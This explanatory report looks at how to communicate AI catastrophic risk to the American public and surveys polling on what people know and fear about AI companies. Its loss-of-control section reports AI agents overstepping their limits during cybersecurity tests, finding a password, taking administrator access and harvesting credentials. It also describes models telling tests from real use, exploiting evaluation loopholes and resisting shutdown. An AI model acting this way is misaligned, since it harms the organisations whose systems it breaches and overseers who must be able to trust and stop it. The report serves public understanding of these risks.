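# Communicating AI risk to the general public: what people know about AI companies and what they need to understand

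## The audience, the two dangers and the communicator's job

Public communication about AI risk means explaining to people with no technical training how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm. Scientists, campaign groups, journalists, governments and AI companies all do it. Much of the debate concerns catastrophic risk, the possibility of harm as severe as mass death, a permanent loss of human control or human extinction. People could deliberately use AI to cause such harm, or AI systems could act against their developers' intentions in ways nobody can stop. Research on how to explain either danger is new and mostly American. Much of it dates from 2025 and 2026, when AI systems and public opinion about them changed quickly.

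### The companies

A few firms build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Meta and several Chinese firms also build large models. A model is a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text, images and other data. Engineers do not write out its behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood.

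The companies sell access to these models. Ordinary users get a chatbot, free or by subscription, while businesses pay to build the models into their own software. A growing share of the products are agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, a record according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

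The companies' stated goals go well beyond chatbots. OpenAI and Google DeepMind speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term that Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains as AI that can match or surpass people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability. One proposed way to reach it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus, the document a firm must give investors before selling shares, and concluded that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan. On its own page for investors, Anthropic describes cures for major diseases and much faster economic growth as possible if people manage the technology well.

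### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons work. In 2025, as Veiga recounts, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. The company thought the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. AI systems have already acted against their developers' intentions. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected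 more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, and Mills does not report any trouble stopping them. An incident like this would be a full loss of control if people could not stop it.

Some official definitions of "loss of control" are stricter than others. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a looser test in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which is that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A serious failure that people eventually contain might meet the panel's definition but not the stricter one. Bengio and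 colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The panel wrote in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and found that stopping that incident did not guarantee that people could keep agents under control. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so the change of tone probably has more to do with what happened between the two publications than with a change of personnel. Even so, the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

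The two dangers need different explanations because only misuse requires a malicious person. Listeners already know that criminals and hostile states exist, so they need to learn what AI gives attackers: skills they lack, speed, or the ability to attack many targets at once. Loss of control has no familiar culprit, so listeners have to accept that a system could do great damage even though everyone involved meant well. They will reasonably ask why it would do so and why nobody would switch it off. The UN panel names three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (the system pursues something its makers did not want), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Describing an evil machine would make the account easier to follow but inaccurate, because none of these conditions involves hatred or revenge.

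The two dangers also need different remedies. Identity checks and bans can keep a criminal from using a model, but they do little about a model that goes wrong while its own developers are using it, because they are authorized users. A real case may involve both dangers, since someone could release an agent on purpose and then be unable to stop it.

### Where safeguards come in

Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. They matter to both dangers but fail differently in each. In misuse, a person gets around them. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and the maker cannot recall such a model after releasing it.

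In a loss of control, the AI system itself gets around the safeguards. The same report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Some protections help against both dangers. For instance, strong security around a model's files would make it harder for thieves to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

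In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Measures against loss of control were among the weakest parts, because most companies described open research questions instead of the specific protections the reviewers looked for. The scores are about a year old and rate written commitments, which may differ from what a company does in practice. But Anthropic also warns in its 2026 prospectus, as Mills reports, that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures. Veiga notes that people had disabled some guardrails in the summer's OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, which makes those cases weaker evidence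 about the safeguards on products that the public uses.

### The informed audience

The informed audience is people who have heard of the main AI companies and follow the news but have no technical training in AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a rough idea of its size in the United States. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its standing panel in February 2026 and found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% had heard a little. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, 44% had heard a lot, 43% had heard a little, and the remaining 13% had heard nothing or gave no answer.

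That 44% is probably the closest available proxy for the informed audience, though a rough one. Someone can hear a lot about ChatGPT without knowing who makes it, and the figure also includes software engineers. Hearing about chatbots also doesn't mean using them, and about half of the adults in the survey did not use them.

Experts already know the vocabulary and mostly want evidence. People who have never heard of the companies need to learn what a chatbot is before they can understand a warning about one. The informed audience already has a mental model of AI, a picture of how it works from which people infer what could go wrong, so it needs neither a technical paper nor a first introduction. When Pew asked which technology came to mind first at the mention of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. People who picture a chatbot answering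 questions may conclude that the worst it can do is give a bad answer, while those who picture the film may expect a hostile machine. Neither picture includes an agent that finds a password while carrying out an assigned task.

### Four aims

A communicator may want this audience to understand a danger, worry about it, support a policy, or act. A message may achieve one of these aims without advancing the others, though campaigners can easily assume that each leads to the next.

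*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared audience members' answers before and after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University about the existential risk from AI. Their median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority, and people who had known least about the subject tended to shift most. The increase in worry is striking, but people who choose to attend a science talk, and whose median estimate is already 50%, are hardly typical of the public. The results also don't show that attendees could now explain how control might fail, that they favoured any particular law, or that they did anything about the risk the next week.

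An experiment on a different subject supports the same conclusion. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people read a news article about universal basic income, with or without a label marking it as AI-generated. The label made readers see the article as less accurate, but it had limited effects on their interest in the policy, support for it and general concern about misinformation.

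People can also support the same position without sharing the same worry. In November 2026, Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the thing it warns about. And a person who fears AI may still oppose a slowdown because they believe China would continue regardless.

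Whether people act on an issue depends heavily on its salience, which is how high it ranks among the problems they care about. A voter may think AI is dangerous and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

Framing, the choice of which aspect of a subject to put first and how to describe it, can affect all four aims. Responses to Anthropic's prospectus show how widely framing can vary. Mills led with its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz complained that the same filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down.

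Every communicator has to choose a frame, even one who only wants to inform. Informing succeeds when listeners can accurately describe the danger and the main doubts about it, even if they decide that the risk is small, whereas persuading succeeds only if they agree. A persuader therefore has a reason to leave the disabled guardrails out of the story of the summer's break-ins, while someone trying to inform has to include them.

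### Public warnings from 2023 to 2026

Warnings about AI are older than the AI industry. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control. Within a decade, Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, warned that people might be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives.

The best-known modern warning is a single sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023). In it, the signatories called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The center, a nonprofit, kept the statement short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and a succinct statement might help, according to the preamble on its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* page. The signatories included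 the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The heads of three AI companies that went on building more powerful models also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The sentence gives no mechanism, date or policy, which made it easier for a broad group to sign but means readers today learn little from it. By 2026 the warnings had become more specific and came from a wider range of groups. In March, trade unions, religious organisations and parents' groups were among the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

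Warnings about AI became more frequent after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins in July. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading AI scientists backed him. One of them, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Veiga reported his warning that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents working together could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months. On 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told governments that the companies admitted their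 products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions.

Not everyone agrees that AI risk is urgent. Veiga found no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is or how soon one might come. President Trump played down the need for government checks on AI development, though he acknowledged a need for some regulation.

The alliance of 2023 had also weakened. The Center for AI Safety, which had gathered the company heads' signatures for its extinction statement, led the campaign against Anthropic in November 2026, just before the company's share sale. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

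## What people already know about AI companies and their systems

Most Americans recognise the names of the leading AI products. Far fewer can tell one AI company from another. Most also choose a wrong answer when pollsters test how well they understand a chatbot. A person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

### Names and products

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters from the online panel of the polling company YouGov. In March 2026, the three Caltech researchers showed the voters a list of technology companies and asked which ones they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Fewer had heard of OpenAI (74%), the chip maker Nvidia (54%), Anthropic (47%) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (42%). Only 15% had heard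 of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The list also included an invented company, Moros, to catch people who tick boxes at random. Only 1.8% of the voters claimed to have heard of it, so false claims were rare. Fewer voters would probably have named Anthropic without a list, since recognizing a name is easier than recalling it.

Voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than those with a high school education or less, and 20 points more likely to have heard of OpenAI. Men were more likely than women to have heard of both companies, by about 12 points for Anthropic and 8.5 for OpenAI.

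Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic and 10 points more likely to have heard of OpenAI. They don't seem to follow AI news much more closely. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March, 81% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Anthropic's dispute with the US military over the use of its models was in the news that spring and may have made Democrats more likely to remember the name, but the Caltech researchers did not ask where people had heard of each company.

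The age gaps are harder to trust. Voters aged 18 to 30 were 29 points more likely than those 65 and over to say they had heard of DeepSeek, and 13 points more likely to say they had heard of OpenAI. But they were also 8 to 14 points less likely to say they had heard of the five giants, and about 3 points more likely to claim they knew Moros. Almost all Americans under 30 must have heard of Google, so some of the younger respondents were probably answering carelessly.

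Products are often better known than the companies that make them. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults which AI tools they had heard of and which they had used in the past 30 days. The table combines these answers with the company figures from Alvarez and colleagues.

| Company and product | Heard of the company (March) | Heard of the product (June) | Used the product in the past 30 days (June) |
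|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 74% | 90% | 45% |
| Google, Gemini | 96% | 83% | 46% |
| Microsoft, Copilot | at least 92% | 66% | 20% |
| Meta, Meta AI | at least 92% | 67% | 11% |
| Anthropic, Claude | 47% | 51% | 9% |
| xAI, Grok | 15% | 51% | 8% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek | 42% | 31% | 3% |

The first two columns come from different samples, three months apart, and the last column leaves out the 4% of adults who had heard of none of the tools. DeepSeek and its product share a name, but their figures are still 11 points apart, which gives a rough idea of how much the surveys differ. The 36-point gap between xAI and Grok is too large to be explained by differences between the surveys. Verasight's list described Grok as belonging to "xAI / Elon Musk", which probably raised recognition of Grok, since people who have never heard of xAI know who Musk is.

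Almost everyone knows Google, Microsoft and Meta, but they know them for search, office software and social media. The Caltech survey did not ask whether people knew that Google builds some of the most capable AI models. Someone who hears a warning about "the AI companies" may not think of Google.

People also often recognize a product's name without using the product. By Verasight's figures, roughly one in six adults who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. In spring 2026, the polling company Morning Consult found that awareness of Claude had risen from about 27% to about 39%. Among people aged 65 and over, awareness had risen by 22 points, but only about 3% actively used Claude. The research group Epoch AI (2026) ran three survey waves with the pollster Ipsos in March and April. The share of adults who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in the first wave and 4.3% in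 the last. In the third quarter of the year, 9% of respondents told Echelon Insights that they had used Claude in the past twelve months, compared with 47% for ChatGPT.

Awareness of Anthropic has probably grown since these polls. The latest figures date from June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins and well before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). No comparable polls seem to have appeared since the listing, so the 47% is best read as a figure for last spring.

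### What people can say about the companies

The political research firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). It named six companies, five of them with their best-known AI product, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any. Most had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart.

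This evidence is useful but limited. Slingshot gives no percentage for "most", and the question asked about strong feelings, so a person who knew the companies well but felt neutral about them might have given an equally short answer. However, the question told people which company made which chatbot, and even with that help many could not say more.

Those who did have opinions talked about ethics, privacy, surveillance and profit. Several praised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), a 62-year-old woman in Ohio said the refusal had made her more positive about Anthropic than about any of the other companies. Views of Grok depended mostly on what people already thought of Musk. People seem to learn about AI companies through conflicts and famous owners, much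 as they learn about politicians, and such stories contain little about what the systems can do.

Many people miss even a large news story. Slingshot described to respondents an incident in which Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. In their answers, 13% of respondents mentioned that they had not heard about it. The true share is probably higher, because the question was about how they felt about the incident, not whether they knew of it.

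Verasight found a similar gap in a June survey. About half of respondents (51%) had heard of Claude, but when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

In February, Pew Research Center asked people for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". After chatbots and robots, the most common answers were images and videos (7%) and generative AI or large language models (6%), the technical name for the models behind chatbots. Only 1% named a technology company. That figure understates how prominent the companies are, because the question asked for a type of AI and people who named a chatbot brand were counted under chatbots (Pew Research Center, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026).

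Fewer than 0.5% of respondents mentioned agents, a more revealing figure because agents are a type of AI. Pew asked before the summer's break-ins brought agents into the news, and a person's first association doesn't show everything they know. Even so, agents were hardly part of the public's picture of AI early in the year, although they matter a great deal to misuse and loss of control.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

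The best test of the public's understanding is a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. They published the full data, and the education scholar Punya Mishra analysed the knowledge questions in his blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

People did well on what chatbots do: 86% knew that they write and answer questions with text. They did much worse on what happens after someone types a question:

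| What the AI is doing when it answers | Share who chose this |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

With four options, blind guessing would produce 25% correct answers, and the survey's margin of error was 3.2 points. The public therefore did about as well as chance. But people were not guessing at random, because the four answers would then have been about equally popular. Almost half held a specific misconception, which is harder to correct than a lack of knowledge.

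Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% choosing the database. The screen looks the same whether a program has retrieved a stored answer or composed a new one, so people can't tell which it did from ordinary use. Using a chatbot teaches people how to phrase a request and when the result is useful, but they need an explanation to learn how the chatbot produces its text.

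Using AI like a search engine probably reinforces the mistaken idea that it works by looking things up. Pew Research Center found that 86% of chatbot users search for information with them, and that 60% of all adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Many chatbots do search the web before they answer, so the idea is partly right for some answers, but the model still composes the text.

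When asked how AI learns to write, 39% of respondents knew that it "read huge amounts of text". Another 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for it, and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates and frequent users were more likely to know the correct answer. Use is therefore at least somewhat related to understanding, though this may be because frequent users read more about AI.

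About half (51%) knew that "hallucination" means AI making things up. Of the rest, 21% took the word literally and thought the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. Non-users scored 52% and users 49%, a difference too small to mean much. Some of the wrong answers may reflect the odd choice of word more than ignorance of the problem, because a person can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing that this is called hallucinating.

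Mishra worries mainly that people who believe AI answers come from a database will trust false ones. The belief that AI follows written rules may matter just as much for how people understand the larger dangers. If programmers had written down everything an AI system does, any harmful behaviour would be deliberate or a bug that somebody could find and delete. Developers cannot fix a trained model that way, because no line of code contains the behaviour.

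### What the companies want to build

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports an American poll by the research firm Public First in which 44% of respondents said they had not been aware that many leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence. The real share may have been higher, because people do not always like to admit missing something.

The report appeared in May 2024, and its figure is best treated as out of date. At the time, only 13% of Americans said they used a chatbot regularly. By February 2026, about a quarter told Pew Research Center that they used one every day. Warnings about superintelligence have also been in the news far more often since the report appeared. More people must know about the goal today, but it is unclear how many more. A 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits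 on advanced AI, does not measure this, because respondents were told about the companies' plans before they gave their views.

In the Public First poll, many people assumed that AI models had the usual strengths of a computer, such as mathematics and a perfect memory, but were weak at common sense and at sounding sympathetic. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues considered this almost the opposite of the truth. Models have since become very good at mathematics, so that part of the belief is now correct. More than 40% of respondents also thought that an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. People who believe this may dismiss a warning about very capable AI because they think it is about machines with feelings.

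### Tested knowledge, self-rated knowledge and regulation

In the same 2024 poll, 32% were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work. A similar share, 28%, passed the Searchlight question a year later, but nothing shows that the two groups were the same kind of people. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey that the research firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute, is more informative because it measured both confidence and knowledge. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, it asked 2,000 adults to rate their own knowledge and then tested whether they knew what AI could already do.

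On the 16-point test, 24% of adults scored high, with at least 12 correct answers, 61% scored between 8 and 11, and 15% scored lower. Many knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

People's scores only loosely matched how they rated their own knowledge. Among the high scorers, 45% called their knowledge basic and 35% called it working knowledge, so at most 20% called it advanced or expert. Asking people how much they know is therefore a poor way to gauge their knowledge, and asking them to explain something works better.

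Both measures were also linked to views on regulation. Some form of regulation was the most popular approach in every group, but high scorers supported it more strongly and saw the risks as better reasons to hold back. For example, 79% of them considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, while low scorers' first choice was technology companies.

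People who rated themselves as advanced or expert resembled the low scorers more than the high scorers. They also favoured regulation, and their most popular approach was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals. Yet 46% of them supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of low scorers and 52% of people who worked in AI. Some of the AI workers may know more than the test measured, and they also have a financial interest in the industry. Another possibility is that some respondents agreed with almost everything, including the statement that they were experts.

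The survey can't show that teaching people about AI makes them want stricter rules. High scorers were older and better educated than low scorers, and either difference could explain some of the gap in opinion. The test also counted people as knowledgeable partly for believing that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown. Anyone who believes this has a reason to want regulation, so some of the link between knowledge and opinion was built into the score. A test limited to neutral facts, such as how a model learns, would measure the link more fairly.

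### What an informed reader probably knows

These surveys cover all adults or all registered voters, so people who follow the news will do better on some questions. An informed reader almost certainly knows ChatGPT and has probably heard of OpenAI and Anthropic. They know that Musk owns Grok and may remember that Anthropic quarrelled with the military. They know that a chatbot writes text and may well know that it can make things up.

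People probably can't say how the main companies differ in what they build or how they handle safety. Even people who use a chatbot every day are more likely to think it looks answers up than composes them, and they may well assume that programmers wrote the rules it follows. They may have heard the word "superintelligence" without realising that several companies are trying to build it. What people know about agents is hardest to judge, because Pew asked its question before the break-ins made headlines. They may remember that an AI system broke into a company's computers without knowing how a chatbot could do that.

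## How worried people are, and how to read the polls

Most Americans say they worry about AI, including that it could threaten human survival, but very few name it among the country's most important problems. The level of worry in any one poll depends on whom the pollsters reached and how they worded the question.

### Concern in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll released on 30 September, after that month's warnings about AI agents. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The 73% in the headlines combines the 38% of adults who said they were very concerned and the 35% who said they were somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

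A person can be somewhat concerned about a catastrophe that "could potentially" happen and still think it unlikely, so the 73% figure does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect one. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The two polls are months apart and asked different groups, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between worrying about a possibility and expecting it.

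Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to pick one even if they were very worried about both, so more than a third of Americans may worry about agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

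One reason for the preference may be how people picture the technology. In October 2025, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed and 33% disagreed. People who agree are likely to look for a human to blame. The survey predates the summer's break-ins, which may have changed some minds.

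Most people also think that AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The table compares this poll with others by Fox News (reported in RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026).

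| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Pew counted people who were not sure, whereas YouGov's three answers add up to 100%, so the 8-point rise between the middle two rows does not show that alarm grew over those three months. Among people in the Pew poll who gave a view on the pace, 75% said "too quickly", which is more than in the YouGov poll.

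Comparing the same pollster's results on the same question over time is a better way to detect a real change in opinion. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, after the break-ins and the warnings, the figure was 53%. In Gallup's (2026) annual survey with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good did rise, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, but this returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%.

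CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac offered four options. 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". That condition makes stopping sound temporary, so it may have attracted people who would reject an outright ban.

### Five surveys side by side

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems. His comparison is a good exercise in reading polls because the five pollsters asked about roughly the same thing in different ways. Three of them show how much the answer options matter:

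| Survey (2026) | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Whether they felt more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley, May | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their daily lives | 55% | none offered | 34% |

A journalist could truthfully write that 9% of Americans are positive about AI, or that a third are, because many people choose a middle answer when a poll offers one and have to lean one way or the other when it doesn't. Gallup's 39% also looks much milder than Quinnipiac's 55%, but over half of Gallup's respondents chose the middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

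The middle option does not fully explain the difference in results, because the polls also asked about different things. Pew asked about feelings, and a person can feel more concerned than excited about AI while expecting it to do more good than harm. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, where many people find AI useful.

The other two surveys, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center and by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, also found more negative views than positive ones. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". It is therefore well established that negative views outnumber positive ones, but the ratio varies from less than two to one at Quinnipiac to almost six to one at Pew.

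Roser also notes that Pew's ratio was only about two to one in 2021. Concern has almost certainly grown since then, but how much is less certain, because the 2021 question began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", a phrase that probably brought to mind something duller than today's AI.

### Whom the pollster reached

Roser used only probability samples, which recruit people at random from the population. Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four used online panels whose members had been invited at random, mostly by post. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its probability panel. Careless answers are a particular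 problem among young respondents, as the invented company in the Caltech survey also suggested.

YouGov (2026) draws its respondents from an opt-in panel and selects them to resemble the population. CBS News (2026) conducted its May poll with YouGov, so its September results probably come from the same kind of sample. These polls are still useful, and their findings on AI broadly agree with those from probability samples. But a surprising result from an opt-in poll needs confirmation from another source, especially if it concerns young people or a very small group.

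A probability sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In AP-NORC's July poll (AP-NORC, 2026), about 25% of the households approached had joined the panel, and about 30% of the panel members invited completed the survey, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, but weighting cannot fully correct for a difference that nobody measured. For example, people who agree to answer surveys might trust institutions more than people who refuse.

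The margin of error covers only the random error from surveying a sample instead of everyone, and it is larger for smaller groups. In that July poll it was 3.7 percentage points for all adults, 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents, so a gap of a few points between the parties could easily be due to chance.

The phrase "randomly selected" can also mislead. Bryson Gillette used it for all 2,000 respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey, whom the firm reached by text message and through a panel. A random selection from a panel that anyone may join is still an opt-in sample, because the people on the list chose to be there.

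### Wording and sponsors

Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that in May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted AI companies to work slowly and avoid errors, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred fast development with mistakes along the way. The question paired slowness with getting things right and speed with error, and it seems to have had no middle option. AP-NORC asked a plainer question more than a year later, after far more alarming news, and got 64%.

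News outlets can use loaded wording too, as Axios did, but a sponsor with a cause has more reason to use it and to publish only the results that help. An industry group could probably lower support for a slowdown by asking whether America should let China take the lead. Readers should look for the full question, the answer options and whatever the interviewer told people beforehand. They should give little weight to a percentage published without these details.

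Even when a poll question is neutral, people have to decide for themselves what "AI" means. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many concerned as excited. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the pollster Second Raven asked 500 adults the Ipsos question in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had in mind when they answered.

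Half agreed that the benefits were greater and 20% disagreed. Most had considered only their own experience, such as finding information or saving time, and 62% of this group agreed while 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. Respondents gave their reasons after they had answered, and people who already dislike AI may be quicker to mention jobs or surveillance. The smaller group also had only about 180 members. Still, Eom and colleagues found a similar divide when they asked directly about each level: 49% of adults thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought so for themselves.

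### Party, age and sex

Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI in late 2025. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans saw a very high risk to society. By June 2026, according to Roser, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gaps were wider in September. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

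These questions differ, so they cannot show exactly how fast the gap grew. Answers to the pace question suggest a possible cause. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said "too fast". In AP-NORC's September poll, the share of Democrats was almost the same, but the share of Republicans was 14 points lower. The change of pollster could explain part of that difference. Another likely reason is that President Trump has argued against slowing down, which gives his supporters a position to follow.

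Democrats and Republicans still agree on the main aim. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow found similar shares in both parties. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more, 21% trusting the Republicans more and 39% trusting neither.

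Young adults are more negative about AI than older adults, even though they use it more. Semafor reports that nearly half of people aged 18 to 29 in the Gallup and Bentley survey thought AI did more harm than good. That survey used a probability panel, so careless opt-in respondents cannot explain the result. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, link their growing concern to jobs. YouGov's May poll found young adults more likely to fear for jobs they depend on, but also more likely to expect economic gains that benefit everyone.

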